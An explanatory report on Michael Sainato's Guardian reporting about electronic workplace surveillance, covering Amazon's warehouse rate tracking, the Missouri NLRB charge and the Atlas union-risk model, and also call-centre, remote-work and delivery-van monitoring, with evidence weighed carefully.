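# Michael Sainato's reporting on electronic surveillance at work and workers' efforts to limit it

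## Who is Michael Sainato, and what has he reported about surveillance at work?

Michael Sainato is a labor reporter for Guardian US, the American operation of the British newspaper the Guardian. He covers unions, strikes, pay and working conditions. Some of his reporting is about electronic monitoring, in which employers collect data on workers through tools such as handheld scanners, cameras, call recorders, location trackers and keystroke loggers. Employers use the data to see where people are and how fast they work, and sometimes to decide whom to discipline or fire.

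Two of Sainato's articles on the subject can be firmly identified, one from May 2024 about an Amazon warehouse in Missouri and one from May 2026 about a union poll. Two articles can only introduce a subject this large, and most of the evidence on how monitoring affects people comes from other sources.

### Career

Sainato graduated from Binghamton University, where he majored in English language and literature. He began contributing to the Guardian in November 2014, and Guardian US hired him as a labor reporter a little over eight years later, according to *Guardian US hires Sainato to cover labor* (Roush, 2023).

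In between, he wrote for magazines, mostly about people who were in disputes with their employers or short of money. The Nation's *Michael Sainato* page has two pieces from 2018. That June, he wrote about the Coalition of Immokalee Workers, a farmworkers' group that planned to rally at the Wendy's shareholder meeting and press the chain to join its fair-labor initiative. In August, he wrote about striking port truckers in California who wanted an end to misclassification, the practice of treating employees as independent contractors. For In These Times, he covered a company's attempt to decertify its union (strip it of its legal standing as the workers' representative) and a lockout of nearly six months in which the employer cut off healthcare.

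Vice's *Michael Sainato* page lists three stories from the first months of the pandemic. Two, from March 2020, covered hourly workers losing health insurance and tenants facing eviction. The third, from July, covered Indian garment workers who accused a factory making H&M clothes of using the pandemic to break their union. Vice also ran his story on unionized Disney World workers living in cheap motels. None of these headlines mentions monitoring.

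He also has a newsletter, The Labor Report, which he describes as news on trending labor topics, with extended material from his reporting for the Guardian and other outlets.

Sainato also covers subjects other than labor for the Guardian. A third-party index of his articles, *Michael Sainato*, includes summer 2026 stories on a campus shooting in Virginia, a black bear that scratched a teenage hiker and a plan to cull geese in Alabama, as well as stories on farm workers, wind-industry jobs and executive pay. No story on that list is about employers monitoring workers. The closest is a July story about a New York school district's plan to put a humanoid robot and an AI teaching assistant in a high school. Teachers there objected to the data collection out of concern for their students' privacy rather than their own.

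### The articles on monitoring

The Guardian published the first of the two articles, "'You feel like you're in prison': workers claim Amazon's surveillance violates labor law", on 21 May 2024. It covered an unfair labor practice charge in which Amazon workers in St. Peters, Missouri, alleged that the company's surveillance and algorithms interfered with their right to organize. People's World also covered the charge in *Missouri Amazon workers file charges, say company tramples on right to organize*. Such a charge is an allegation, not a finding, and is filed with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the US federal agency that handles private-sector union elections and complaints of this kind.

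Sainato's article quotes Seema Patel, a fellow and lecturer at Stanford Law School, whose remarks appear in the school's *You feel like you're in prison* (2024), a short entry about the article. Patel argued that AI lets warehouse employers such as Amazon record video of their workers around the clock, often with audio, process it by algorithm, and use it to discipline hundreds of thousands of people "in a way that no human manager or group of managers could even do". A supervisor can watch only a few people at once and will forget most of what happened by the end of the week, while a recording system has neither limit. Patel's remarks are an expert's opinion about what the technology makes possible, and do not establish what Amazon did with any particular recording in Missouri.

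The second article came out on 12 May 2026 and reported on a poll by the AFL-CIO, the main federation of US labor unions.

Only these two articles are confirmed. Sainato has written for the Guardian for more than a decade, covering warehouses, delivery work and call centres among other subjects, and he may well have written about monitoring on other occasions. Two articles are too few to support any claim about how his coverage of the subject has changed over time. Records can easily omit a byline. Stanford Law School's entry for the 2024 article, for example, gives the title, date and newspaper but leaves the author field blank.

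Two other Guardian pieces on related subjects could be mistaken for Sainato's. Steven Greenhouse wrote the January 2024 article on AI surveillance and unions, according to Privacy International's *US and Canadian unions push for protection against workplace surveillance*. Nazrul Islam wrote a May 2026 opinion piece on AI and control over workers.

### How he reports

Sainato's method can be described only roughly here, because the evidence comes from listings and summaries of his articles, not their full text. The summaries in the *Michael Sainato* index are unsigned and read as if software wrote them. Still, the available material suggests that his stories usually start from a document or a group of workers, bring in people who can speak about the subject, and include a reply from whoever is being criticized.

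His July 2026 story on farm workers, for instance, rested on a United Farm Workers Foundation survey of 2,250 people, 92% of whom said that immigration raids and deportations had affected their employment. The same summary includes the Department of Homeland Security's defense of worksite enforcement. His August story on executive pay used an AFL-CIO report, quoted the federation's secretary-treasurer, and noted that Tesla did not immediately comment. Another July story drew on an analysis of more than 40,000 NLRB cases, which found that the agency under President Trump was dismissing a significantly higher share of charges from unions and workers. That story has some bearing on monitoring, since the Missouri workers took their complaint to the NLRB.

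As far as an outsider can tell, the 2024 Amazon article fits the pattern, drawing on a legal filing, workers' claims and a law lecturer. Its headline uses "claim", which attributes the allegation to the workers, but editors usually write headlines, so Sainato may not have chosen the word.

A known weakness of this approach is that unions and advocacy groups choose which surveys to run and which workers to put forward, so reporting that starts from their material partly reflects those choices. Including a company's reply only partly corrects for this, because companies often decline to comment or answer in generalities. Even accurate testimony may not show how common an experience is.

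Sainato gives no opinion of his own on workplace monitoring in these sources. The description of The Labor Report lists what subscribers will get and contains no opinion on monitoring. He has spent years writing about workers in conflict with employers, but a reporter's beat is partly an assignment, so it doesn't show what policies he favors. The comparison of a warehouse to a prison in one of his articles comes from a worker.

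### Recording work and deciding about workers

Electronic monitoring is the broadest idea in this field, and it is not new. Hanley and Hubbard (2020) count even punching a timecard as surveillance in *Eyes Everywhere*, a report for the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power. The tools have changed, though. The Human Technology Institute (2026) found products on the Australian market ranging from email trackers to spyware and wearable neurotechnology, with employers using such tools in factories, shops, truck fleets and law offices.

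Critics call such software "bossware", and some use the word for the hardware too. *Are You Sure You're Not Being Surveilled At Work?* (Lansing, 2026) describes a California report on workplace surveillance by a coalition of research and labor organizations. The coalition's examples include GPS trackers, microphones and programs that record a worker's facial features, eye movements, gait or voice. Some of these systems keep collecting data after working hours.

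Employers have ordinary reasons for some monitoring. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario accepts that it can serve safety, training and cybersecurity, but judges that a disproportionate amount is meant to control workers and raise their output. Hanley and Hubbard are much harsher about Amazon, but they also accept that a firm may want to measure performance to pay bonuses. They cite old figures from the research firm Gartner. In a 2019 survey, half of 239 companies used some form of employee surveillance, and the forecast for 2020 was 80%.

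A productivity score is a number that an employer computes from monitoring data to show how fast or how actively someone works. Office software can turn keystrokes and screen captures into what Hanley and Hubbard call an "intensity score". In Amazon's warehouses, by their account, a handheld scanner sends the worker a task, such as fetching an item, and counts the seconds until the next one. Amazon uses that log to calculate the worker's "rate", for example packages per hour, and "time off task", the time the worker spends not doing what the scanner assigned.

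Whether a worker meets a quota can depend on how the employer calculates the rate. In a hypothetical example, a worker scans 480 items in an eight-hour shift with one 20-minute gap. The rate is 60 items an hour if the gap is counted and about 63 if it is left out. If the employer's threshold is 62, the worker fails by the first method and passes by the second. The log also doesn't record the reason for the gap. Privacy International's *Amazon tracks warehouse workers' "time off task"*, which draws on documents from an NLRB case over a Staten Island warehouse, notes that Amazon's measure includes bathroom visits, conversations with colleagues and navigational errors.

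Workers may not know the threshold either. Hibaq Mohamed, who stowed goods at an Amazon warehouse in Minneapolis and was active in a workers' group there, told Hanley and Hubbard that "We don't know what the rate is" and that people found out when they got a warning. This is one worker's account in an openly critical report, but if workers haven't seen a target, they can't pace themselves against it or dispute it.

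Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, pace, evaluate or discipline work. It needs monitoring data, but an employer can monitor workers without managing them this way, for example by storing camera footage and viewing it only after a theft. *Decentering Tech in the Datafied Work*, a 2026 article in the International Journal of Communication, identifies extensive data collection, automated decisions and predictive analytics as features that worry trade unions in Europe, and points to the risks of more intense work and biased evaluation.

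*Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), a study of Amazon warehouse workers, points out that much of the detailed research on workers' experience of algorithmic management comes from gig platforms such as Uber and Deliveroo. Those findings may not apply to warehouses, where people have shifts and supervisors. The findings are also not all bad. The study cites research in which women doing gig work felt safer because of the tracking, and other research that introduced the term "lenient algorithmic management" for a softer form of the practice.

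For law and bargaining, the most important distinction is between recording what people do and deciding what happens to them. IPPR's *Watching me, watching you* (2023), a British think tank's report on surveillance after the pandemic, separates the collection of data from two later uses, in which machines either interpret the data to inform a decision or make the decision entirely. "Automated decision system" is the usual term for software that does either, whether it recommends a dismissal or carries one out. A rule can restrict one of these steps without restricting the others. The Communications Workers of America, for instance, won a guarantee that managers would not use certain recorded calls to evaluate or discipline workers, according to Privacy International, but the recording could continue.

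It is hard to say where Amazon falls on this line, because accounts differ. Hanley and Hubbard wrote in 2020 that software in the scanners reprimands workers who fall behind, issues warnings and even terminates them. In the documents that Privacy International describes, a manager must ask the person with the most time off task to account for each unproductive stretch, and must impose discipline "when appropriate". The two accounts may describe different sites or different years. But even in the milder one, the software picks out whom to question and which minutes the worker must explain before the manager has any discretion.

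## What did Amazon warehouse workers in Missouri allege?

Workers at STL8, an Amazon warehouse in St. Peters, Missouri, alleged that the company tracked them so closely and set such a fast pace that it interfered with their right to organize. The Missouri Workers Center, which represented them, filed their charge with the NLRB on 20 May 2024, and Sainato's article appeared the next day.

The center alleged that over the previous six months Amazon had maintained "intrusive algorithms and other workplace controls and surveillance" that interfered with employees' rights under Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act. That section gives most private-sector employees the right to organize and act together over pay and conditions, whether or not they have a union. People's World reported that nearly 4,000 people worked at STL8 and called the charge the first of its kind in the country.

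The prison comparison in the Guardian's headline came from Wendy Taylor, a packer at the Missouri warehouse. *'Like you're in prison'*, published in HR Grapevine, a trade publication for personnel managers, repeats more of what she said. Taylor said she couldn't talk properly with coworkers about unsafe conditions and high quotas because Amazon tracked every move. She told the workers center that the pace also harmed her health and made it harder to meet and discuss how to unionize. Her concern about whether workers can talk to each other differs from Seema Patel's comments in the Guardian article, which were about how many people such a system can discipline. Taylor belonged to the organizing committee, so she had a stake in the case, and hers is one account from a very large workplace.

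Amazon told the Guardian that the NLRB had found nothing unlawful and that nobody had yet investigated or proven the charge. Both statements were true a day after the filing, but Amazon's reply didn't address whether the monitoring made it harder for workers to talk.

The NLRB (2024) assigned the charge to its St. Louis office as case 14-CA-342618 and classified it under "coercive actions", a category that includes surveillance. The case was still open in early October 2024, and the charge was the only document on the public docket, although the agency warns that its dockets don't list every step. The outcome is not known.

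### From a scan to a warning

*The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024) describes in detail how Amazon measures warehouse work. The majority staff of the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee wrote the report after an 18-month investigation led by Senator Bernie Sanders.

Amazon tracks each worker's hourly rate and the average number of seconds between scans, which it calls "takt time". It also counts "unknown idle time", when a worker is logged in but inactive, or is logged out for at least 30 minutes in total without a valid reason. If a worker has more than an hour of this in a shift, Amazon logs "time off task". Its earlier, stricter rule counted any unplanned gap of five minutes or more between scans.

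Amazon then compares the numbers with a target. In warehouses with robots, workers told the committee they were expected to stow up to 350 items an hour or pick up to 450. The rate for loading small packages into a heat-sealing machine was 600 an hour, or one every six seconds. A worker at a Missouri warehouse said she had to average seven seconds between scans. One morning a manager messaged her that she had packed 262.54 boxes an hour since 6 a.m. and ranked eighth out of 63 packers. She said managers had a screen with a bar for each worker that changed from gray to blue when the worker was off task.

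A short absence lowers a worker's rate much more when a manager checks it every hour than when the manager waits for the shift total. In an invented example, the target is 300 items an hour, and a worker who otherwise keeps exactly that pace leaves her station for ten minutes. She handles 250 items in that hour, or 83% of the target. To reach 300, she would have to work the other 50 minutes at a pace of 360 an hour. Over a shift with nine working hours, the same absence leaves her 50 items short of 2,700, and she finishes at 98%.

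Discipline for slowness also depends on how fast other workers are. Amazon told the committee that each week it compares eligible workers with others doing the same job in the same building, and that the slowest 5% may face discipline. Only entry-level workers with at least 160 hours on the job are eligible. Repeated discipline leads to dismissal, though Amazon says this is very rare. In 2020, workers could be disciplined only if their rate was also half the expected rate or less. The worker in the example would be safe under that condition even in her bad hour. The committee couldn't establish whether Amazon still applies it. If it doesn't, some workers are always at risk, however fast everybody works, because any ranking has a slowest 5%.

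Idle time can also bring a warning. In December 2023, at a warehouse in DuPont, Washington, Amazon recorded 48 minutes of unknown idle time for one man between 7:30 a.m. and 12:10 p.m. He said he had needed the restroom several times. His manager excused 14 minutes for walking there and back, and gave him a first written warning for the other 34. Managers may not always feel free to excuse idle time. One US warehouse manager said in a union survey that the software automatically generated reports on time off task, which managers were "forced to act on".

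Amazon has repeatedly said that it has no quotas. The Senate committee's staff called this a word game, pointing to a 2020 letter in which the company described its "target performance expectations". In its reply to the committee's report, Amazon agreed that it has expectations but said it bases them on what the team at each site achieves in a given week, adjusted for factors such as the season. It also said employees can see their own performance at any time. Some workers told the committee that they could watch their rate live on a screen, but others said they learned days or weeks later that they had fallen behind.

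Much of the dispute over quotas is about what "quota" means. A standard based on the group's pace isn't fixed, but a worker who falls far enough behind it can still lose their job. The standard may also rise over time if people speed up to avoid warnings and the faster pace becomes normal.

### How monitoring could interfere with organizing

Federal law forbids employers to interfere with Section 7 rights, even unintentionally, so the workers' legal argument doesn't depend on whether Amazon designed its scanners to fight unions.

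*Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing* (Reiber, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how union organizers hold many one-on-one talks with coworkers to map the relationships in a workplace. A worker who has seven seconds between scans can't easily do that on the job. If she goes to another station for five minutes, her rate drops and a manager may ask where she was. She may also stay quiet because she thinks a camera or a log will show whom she was with, even if nobody ever checks.

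According to People's World, the workers relied on a 2022 memo about employer surveillance by Jennifer Abruzzo, then the NLRB's general counsel. Rayfield (2024), writing for the labor-law site OnLabor, also connects the charge to that memo. The general counsel is the agency's chief prosecutor and uses such memos to explain which cases the office plans to bring and on what legal theory. The memos aren't rulings, and a later general counsel can withdraw them.

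Employers have practical reasons to monitor a warehouse. The scan used to time a worker also records where the goods are. *Life in the Amazon Panopticon* (2023), a survey report by the international union federation UNI Global Union, is very hostile to Amazon's methods but accepts that monitoring can direct people to where they're needed, enforce safety rules and guard against theft. Amazon says its algorithms also reduce physical strain by steering workers toward shelves between mid-thigh and shoulder height, and that this has cut the cumulative forces on the lower back by an average of 5% and on the shoulder by 7%.

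An employer could also argue that it pays people to work during their shifts and that they are free to discuss a union on their breaks. But workers may have less time on breaks than the schedule suggests. One US warehouse worker in the UNI survey said 20-minute breaks were timed from scan to scan, so the walk to the break room counted toward the 20 minutes.

The NLRB would have to decide where ordinary supervision ends and interference begins. Any demanding job leaves little time to talk, and supervisors watched workers long before scanners existed. The monitoring didn't stop the STL8 workers from organizing a committee and filing a charge, but they alleged only interference, and making organizing harder can be enough for that. Their case looks strongest on idle time, where a worker may have to explain a few minutes away from her station. The pace of work is a weaker basis, since it would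 be tiring even if nobody recorded it.

### Evidence on pace, injuries and fear

The Senate investigation supports the workers' claims about how closely Amazon tracks people. Nearly 500 current and former workers told the committee about their experiences, and staff interviewed 135 people. Workers supplied more than 1,400 documents, photographs and videos, while Amazon produced 285 documents. One leaked spreadsheet provides evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's memory. It recorded units per hour and time on task for individual workers at one warehouse on a single day, and references in it indicate that managers at more than 60 sites use the same tool.

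Amazon calls the interviews unverified anecdotes and points out that 135 people are a tiny fraction of a US workforce of more than 800,000. The main problem with the sample is that the workers selected themselves. They answered a call from a committee investigating injuries, and people with bad experiences had more reason to answer. A random sample of the same size would estimate the share of workers with a given complaint to within about eight percentage points. These interviews are good evidence of what happens in some warehouses, but they don't reliably show how often it happens.

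Injuries matter to the charge mainly because Taylor said workers needed to discuss them. The committee reviewed STL8's injury log for 2023 and found that most were back, knee, shoulder and wrist injuries from required tasks such as lifting and handling packages. This fits Taylor's description of the work, but a list of injuries can't show whether the warehouse was worse than others. The committee calculated that Amazon's warehouses as a whole recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023.

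Amazon prefers to compare its large warehouses with those of employers that have more than 1,000 workers. It also says that its rate of recordable injuries in the US fell by 28% between 2019 and 2023 while deliveries got faster, and presents this as proof that speed doesn't cause injuries. That argument is weak. Amazon credits the faster deliveries to keeping goods closer to customers, not to people working harder, so they can't show whether a faster pace at a packing station is safe.

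In an internal project called Soteria, Amazon's own researchers studied a period early in the pandemic when the company stopped disciplining people for slowness and gave them more time off. They found that both changes lowered the risk of injury, but Amazon's leaders declined to make them permanent. The company now says its economists found the study flawed. It also cites a Washington state case in which a judge, after six weeks of testimony, held that the state hadn't shown the pace of work to be hazardous. The ruling survived an appeal. The link between pace and injury is still disputed, although slowing down probably reduces the risk for people who repeat the same lift thousands of times a shift.

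The Senate report has much less about organizing itself. It lists interference with the right to organize in an appendix of subjects for further investigation.

The UNI survey offers slightly more direct evidence. The research cooperative Jarrow Insights collected over 2,000 responses from self-identified Amazon workers in eight countries, about 1,600 of them in warehouses. Of all respondents, 58.8% called the monitoring of their productivity excessive, and 57.3% said it had harmed their mental health. Among current workers, 53.5% feared losing their jobs for missing targets. Some of the written comments closely match Taylor's complaint. An Australian warehouse worker recalled that colleagues "were always scared to speak in front of cameras", and an Italian described managers walking the corridors to stop people from talking.

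Those percentages apply only to the people who answered. Jarrow recruited them through social media ads and organizations of Amazon workers, both of which probably attracted people with grievances. UNI also campaigns against the practices it was asking about. The published results don't include the most relevant figure, which is how many people had avoided talking about a union because of monitoring. UNI concludes that an atmosphere of fear impedes organizing, but it infers this from the comments.

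Research on Amazon in Britain found similar problems. Fairwork, a research project on working conditions, interviewed Amazon workers and managers there between late 2022 and April 2024 and found that AI and robotics had left workers feeling more isolated.

### The Atlas documents

Besides tracking productivity, Amazon has faced claims that it watches for union activity directly. In 2020, according to HR Grapevine, it advertised for two intelligence analysts who could monitor "labor organizing threats", then took the advertisements down and called them inaccurate. Much better evidence came out in September 2026, through a complaint that Unifor, a Canadian union, had filed against Amazon at the British Columbia Labour Relations Board. Amazon's internal documents emerged in public hearings, with no order to seal them. Jacobin's *How Amazon Busts Unions, in Its Own Words* (2026) draws on copies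 that Unifor provided.

The documents describe a forecasting model called Atlas. Breese (2026) reports in *Amazon uses AI to monitor union risk in UK warehouses* that the model uses "hundreds of data points", including Reddit posts, employees' answers to internal surveys and any history of industrial action. Each warehouse gets a score between 100 and 900, with lower scores indicating a higher predicted likelihood of union activity or other disruption. Amazon also sorts its warehouses into five tiers. Sixteen sites in the US, Canada and the UK were in Tier 1, the most urgent.

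Press (2026) found in *Amazon's Organizing Map* that the files, which use data from 2024, also list workers' complaints at each site. At DJT6, a warehouse in Riverside, California, workers complained about the rates for stowing and picking. The warehouse had the lowest score of any Tier 2 site in the documents, 223, and its workers have since walked out three times. One warehouse doesn't prove much, but a demanding pace may both give workers a reason to organize and leave them less time to do it.

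Amazon denies that Atlas monitors individuals. A spokesperson told Breese that Atlas works only at the level of a site or building, that the company doesn't track anyone's opinions or union membership, and that Atlas helps it see where employees need more support. The claim that Atlas works only at the site level is compatible with the documents, since a model can combine many people's survey answers into one score for a building. The claim about support seems incomplete, because a passage quoted in Novara Media's *Amazon 'Uses AI in Warehouses to Predict Whether Workers Will Join Unions'* (2026) shows Amazon describing Atlas as a way to evaluate "labour union targets and internal or external labour threats".

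Atlas doesn't fit neatly with the argument in the Missouri charge, either, because people can't fear monitoring they've never heard of. Garfield Hylton, who works at a Tier 1 warehouse near Coventry, learned of Atlas only when his union told him. A secret score would harm workers through how managers acted on it. The manager training that came out with the Atlas files tells managers not to threaten, interrogate, make promises or spy. For instance, if they overhear workers planning a union meeting at a restaurant, they are told not to suddenly decide to eat there.

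In February 2024, Amazon sent a "Rapid Response Team" to YVR2, the warehouse in Delta, British Columbia, that led to the case. Managers questioned workers one by one and phoned absent employees for what they called wellness checks. The labour board found that the union drive was a factor in sending the team, that the calls were meant to tell employees about the drive, and that Amazon tried to add staff to dilute the union's support. Amazon said the team was there to find and fix workplace concerns. *Amazon Is Deploying AI to Spy on Its Workers and Bust Unions* (Rosenblum, 2026) reports that the board certified Unifor in 2025. These findings don't show that an Atlas score prompted Amazon's actions in Delta, and the published accounts don't establish whether STL8 had a score.

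## How are call-centre, remote and delivery workers monitored, and what does it do to them?

Sainato has no confirmed article on monitoring in call centres, remote work or delivery, so all the evidence here is independent of his reporting.

In call-centre, remote and delivery jobs, the software often measures something only loosely related to good work, such as the length of a call or the number of keystrokes, and managers have to decide how much weight to give it. An Amazon scanner, by contrast, counts the items a warehouse worker is there to move.

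### Grading calls

Christl (2023), in *Surveillance and Algorithmic Control in the Call Center*, reviewed several thousand pages of documentation from Genesys, a call-centre software vendor that says its cloud system manages 720,000 workers. The system records exactly when an agent receives a call, answers it, puts the customer on hold and hangs up. It uses those times to calculate figures such as average handle time, which managers can use to rank agents by name. A timer can count down the seconds an agent has left to finish the paperwork after a call.

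The software can also record the conversation, transcribe it and search the transcript for particular words. "Perfect" and "thank you" may earn points, while "unacceptable" and "ridiculous" may lose them. In one sample report, about a call of 3 minutes and 24 seconds, the customer's words scored -30 and the agent's +27, totalling -3. A supervisor who looked only at the total would think the call had gone slightly badly, although the agent had probably spent it calming the customer down. Christl worked from manuals and marketing, which show what employers can do with the software, but he found it unclear how they actually use it.

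Genesys can also count how often an agent ends a call before the customer does. That may catch agents who cut people off, but it would count against someone who hung up on an abusive caller. The home-based agents who spoke to ProPublica were seriously concerned about abuse, and many described strict performance measures that left them constantly afraid of losing their jobs.

Some systems also assess tone of voice. In *It's Always a Losing Game* (Sum, Shi and Fox, 2025), a customer-support worker said that software had wrongly flagged her as angry three times in one call. Each flag sent the call to a supervisor for review, which she said led to more monitoring.

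Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe (2026) interviewed 34 workers for *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace* in 2022 and early 2023. The workers, 22 in the UK and 12 in Greece, worked for the British telecoms company BT or the outsourcing firm Teleperformance. Several complained about "adherence", a measure of how closely an agent's day matches the schedule. A BT worker said his score fell if he went on a break at 10:01 instead of 10:00, or if a call ran a few minutes over, even though he couldn't cut the customer off.

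A few small overruns can make an agent miss an adherence target. Suppose adherence is the share of an eight-hour shift that an agent spends on the scheduled activity, and the target is 96%. If a call runs five minutes into her break, she is off schedule for ten minutes, because the break both starts and ends five minutes late. Two such calls lower her adherence to 95.8%, which is below the target. She may have missed it because she stayed on the line with the two customers who most needed help.

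At Teleperformance in Greece, bonuses depended on these statistics and on two evaluations a week. A BT worker remembered an older colleague whose cases took longer because he tended to listen to the customer before starting the work. The company eventually managed him out. Dencik and her coauthors found their interviewees partly through unions and other interviewees, so, as in the Senate investigation, people with complaints may be overrepresented.

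Timing workers causes the same trouble outside call centres. Bussewitz (2026), in *Your boss's monitoring app didn't just watch you*, describes a clinic pharmacist, Lannie Duong, whose employer tracked the length of her appointments and asked why she took so long. Many of her patients had chronic illnesses, and she often needed an interpreter. As with Amazon's "time off task", the reasons for the extra minutes were missing from the measurement.

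### Scoring activity on a computer

Employers monitored office staff more when people began working from home. According to Axios' *Remote workers are increasingly surveilled, as manager paranoia surges* (2022), managers worried that staff they couldn't see weren't working, and some started tracking keystrokes and mouse clicks or taking screenshots.

A typical program runs in the background, logs typing, mouse movement, open applications and idle time, and converts the log into a score. The employer decides what score is acceptable. An engineer in India who trained chatbots as a side job told Sum and colleagues that, according to his manager, the program Hubstaff would track the websites he visited and take a screenshot every ten minutes. He found out from YouTube that it could also record his mouse and keyboard. Coworkers whom the company had already disciplined told him that he had to keep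 his productivity at 85% or risk removal from the project, but he never learned how the company calculated that figure.

If the score were the share of minutes with some typing or clicking, a worker scoring 85% would have nine minutes an hour for everything else, including reading, thinking and talking on the phone. Some jobs consist mostly of these other tasks. The Register's *Bossware Booms as Bots Determine Whether You're Doing a Good Job* recounts a 2022 New York Times investigation of UnitedHealthcare, where software marked social workers as idle while they were talking to patients, because they weren't touching their keyboards. The company rated them from 1 to 5 on how much they typed.

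Jean-Nicolas Reyt, a management professor quoted in McGill's *Employee monitoring software could alienate remote workers* (2022), thinks keystrokes and webcam photos are usually poor proxies for performance. They may work better for data entry, where typing is most of the job, but a high score could even be a bad sign for a social worker.

The score can also change how people take breaks. A marketing coordinator in Mexico paused her timer whenever she went to the bathroom and had to work later to make up the time. If she skipped breaks, she finished earlier but was exhausted. A former manager in the Canadian government said monitoring singled out people whose habits differed from the norm, such as a worker with irritable bowel syndrome who faced intrusive questions about needing the bathroom often.

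### How workers get around it

Sum and colleagues mainly studied how workers resist monitoring. They found 783 posts about monitoring at work, written from 2019 to 2022, on nine work-related Reddit forums. They analyzed a random sample of 200 and interviewed ten workers and managers from six countries. They identified four main tactics: commiserating with other workers, confusing the software, "soldiering" (deliberately working below one's capacity) and quitting.

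The software is often easy to fool. A coworker of the marketing coordinator finished her work and then clicked around the screen at random to look busy. Teleperformance workers in Greece told Dencik and colleagues about people who put heavy objects on their keyboards. A BT worker said most of her colleagues turned their computer cameras away. Managers sometimes help workers do this. According to The Register, a manager at UnitedHealth told an employee to jiggle her mouse during meetings.

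These tricks protect individuals, but they also make the data worse. Once enough people know how to look active, a high score may mean only that someone has learned what the program counts, and an honest worker who stops to read a long document looks lazy by comparison. The tricks also don't change the rules. Sum and her coauthors conclude that workers' reliance on individual tactics reflects how little power and protection they have.

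Their sample is limited because it came from Reddit, whose users are disproportionately young, white, male and American. The researchers also acknowledge that using the word "surveillance" in their advertisement may have attracted people who already disliked monitoring. Even so, some participants thought some monitoring was useful for training and accountability. One woman who had left a job because of surveillance accepted call recording for training and liability, but objected to cameras and keyloggers in her home.

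### Cameras in delivery vehicles

Amazon has installed ceiling-mounted cameras in delivery vans, with software that alerts supervisors when it detects certain behavior. *Eyes On Drivers*, a newsletter's summary of a CNBC report, lists reading texts, not wearing a seatbelt, speeding and ignoring a stop sign. This system has the clearest justification of those described here, because a driver who texts can kill someone and a supervisor at the depot would not otherwise know about the texting.

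Cameras in delivery vans can flag harmless behavior as dangerous. An Amazon driver whose complaints appeared in Fortune (2023) said that touching the van's central console counted as distracted driving, as did sipping coffee, so she had to pull over to drink. She also said that the cameras sometimes mistook harmless movements such as scratching for dangerous ones. This is one driver's account, but even a very accurate camera will make regular mistakes if it checks often enough. If a camera detected seatbelt use correctly 99% of the time, a driver who buckled up 180 times a day would get nearly two false violations daily.

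A camera can also record a real violation without showing its cause. Drivers interviewed for Labor Notes' *Surveillance, Stress, and No Bathrooms* said that tight deadlines pushed them to speed, run stop signs and skip meals. If a supervisor disciplines a driver but the delivery schedule stays the same, the next driver will face the same pressure.

Some drivers object to the camera itself. Context's *For this Amazon van driver, AI surveillance was the final straw* describes a man who had driven for Amazon since 2019 and quit when the company decided to put a four-lens camera in his van.

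UPS has monitored its drivers for much longer, as Michigan Public's *To Increase Productivity, UPS Monitors Drivers' Every Move* (2014) shows. Its newer cameras can face both the road and the driver and record sound as well as video, according to *UPS Installs On-Truck Surveillance Cameras* by TDU, a reform group within the Teamsters union. UPS can set them to record only after something like a swerve or sudden braking, or to record continuously and even stream live, which lets a manager watch a driver's whole day. The company's 2023 union contract restricts driver-facing cameras, although the World Socialist Web Site's *UPS using AI surveillance cameras from Lytx to monitor drivers* (2025) accuses the union's leaders of overstating that protection.

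### Where the data goes

Others besides the employer may receive the data that monitoring apps collect. Researchers from Vanderbilt, Northeastern and the University of California at Berkeley tested nine widely used apps, including Hubstaff, Deputy and Time Doctor 2. Bussewitz reports that they signed up as an employer, then logged in as a worker and captured what the apps sent out.

All nine apps shared identifying details, including names and email addresses, with outside companies. The researchers documented 121 instances of this sharing involving Facebook, Google, Microsoft and the advertising-technology firm AppLovin. The apps also sent information such as IP addresses and browsing data to 145 outside domains, including one owned by the Russian search company Yandex. A third of the apps could track a worker's precise location while running in the background or while the worker was off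 duty.

This is strong evidence that the data left the apps, because the researchers observed the transmissions directly instead of relying on privacy policies. It doesn't show what the recipients did with the data. Software companies routinely send some data to outside firms for purposes such as finding out why a program crashed, so the 145 domains may not all belong to buyers. The marketing coordinator in Mexico, whose employer had put tracking software on her own computer, wondered whether it explained the targeted advertisements she saw. The findings make her suspicion reasonable but don't confirm it.

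### How common monitoring is, and who gets hurt

The best estimate of how many US workers are electronically monitored comes from Hertel-Fernandez (2024), *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work*. In July 2024, the polling company YouGov put his questions to 1,273 working adults from its online panel and weighted their answers so that the sample resembled the workforce. The margin of error was 3.3 percentage points.

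More than two-thirds of workers (68.5%) reported at least one kind of monitoring some or all of the time, including 44.6% who reported cameras, 36.8% who reported electronic productivity tracking and 26.6% who reported location tracking. Among people who regularly used computers, phones or tablets at work, 52.1% said their employer monitored them. Black workers (82%) and Hispanic workers (73%) reported monitoring more often than white workers (65%), which Hertel-Fernandez attributes to the jobs and industries they work in.

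The headline figure covers some fairly mild practices. The camera question asked about video of "your work or workplace", so a cashier in a shop with an ordinary security camera could say yes. The 36.8% figure is more relevant to productivity scores. The survey may also miss monitoring that workers don't know about. One operations manager told Sum and colleagues that she used GPS to track employees' use of company vehicles but didn't tell them because she thought knowing would make them more anxious.

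Hertel-Fernandez compared people who said their employer tracked their productivity "all the time" with people who said it never did. Of the first group, 46% said they had to work faster than was safe or healthy, against 15% of the second. The first group also reported more anxiety at work (53% against 41%) and more injuries in the past year (about 9% against 4%).

These are associations, and they could exist even if monitoring harmed nobody. Employers may monitor people most in jobs that are already fast and dangerous, or install cameras after an accident. Anxious people may also be more likely to notice monitoring. Hertel-Fernandez adjusted for industry, occupation, employer size, age, job tenure and other factors, and the gap in injuries shrank only a little, to 9.6% against 5.2%. That makes it less likely that the gap exists because employers monitor dangerous jobs more, but two jobs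 in the same broad occupation can still carry very different risks, and the adjustment can't show whether the monitoring or the injury came first. Only about 7% of the sample, roughly 90 people, had been injured, so the injury figures are less certain than those on pace. A trial in which an employer introduced tracking at randomly chosen sites first would be far more convincing.

Still, the result on pace is large and fits what call-centre workers and drivers describe. Constant tracking probably makes at least some people work too fast.

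### Coaching or discipline

The usual reasons for monitoring are safety, training and measuring performance, but some monitoring also directly benefits workers. Hertel-Fernandez cites panic buttons with GPS for hotel housekeepers and cameras that warn people about dangerous machinery. Call recordings can also settle a dispute with a customer.

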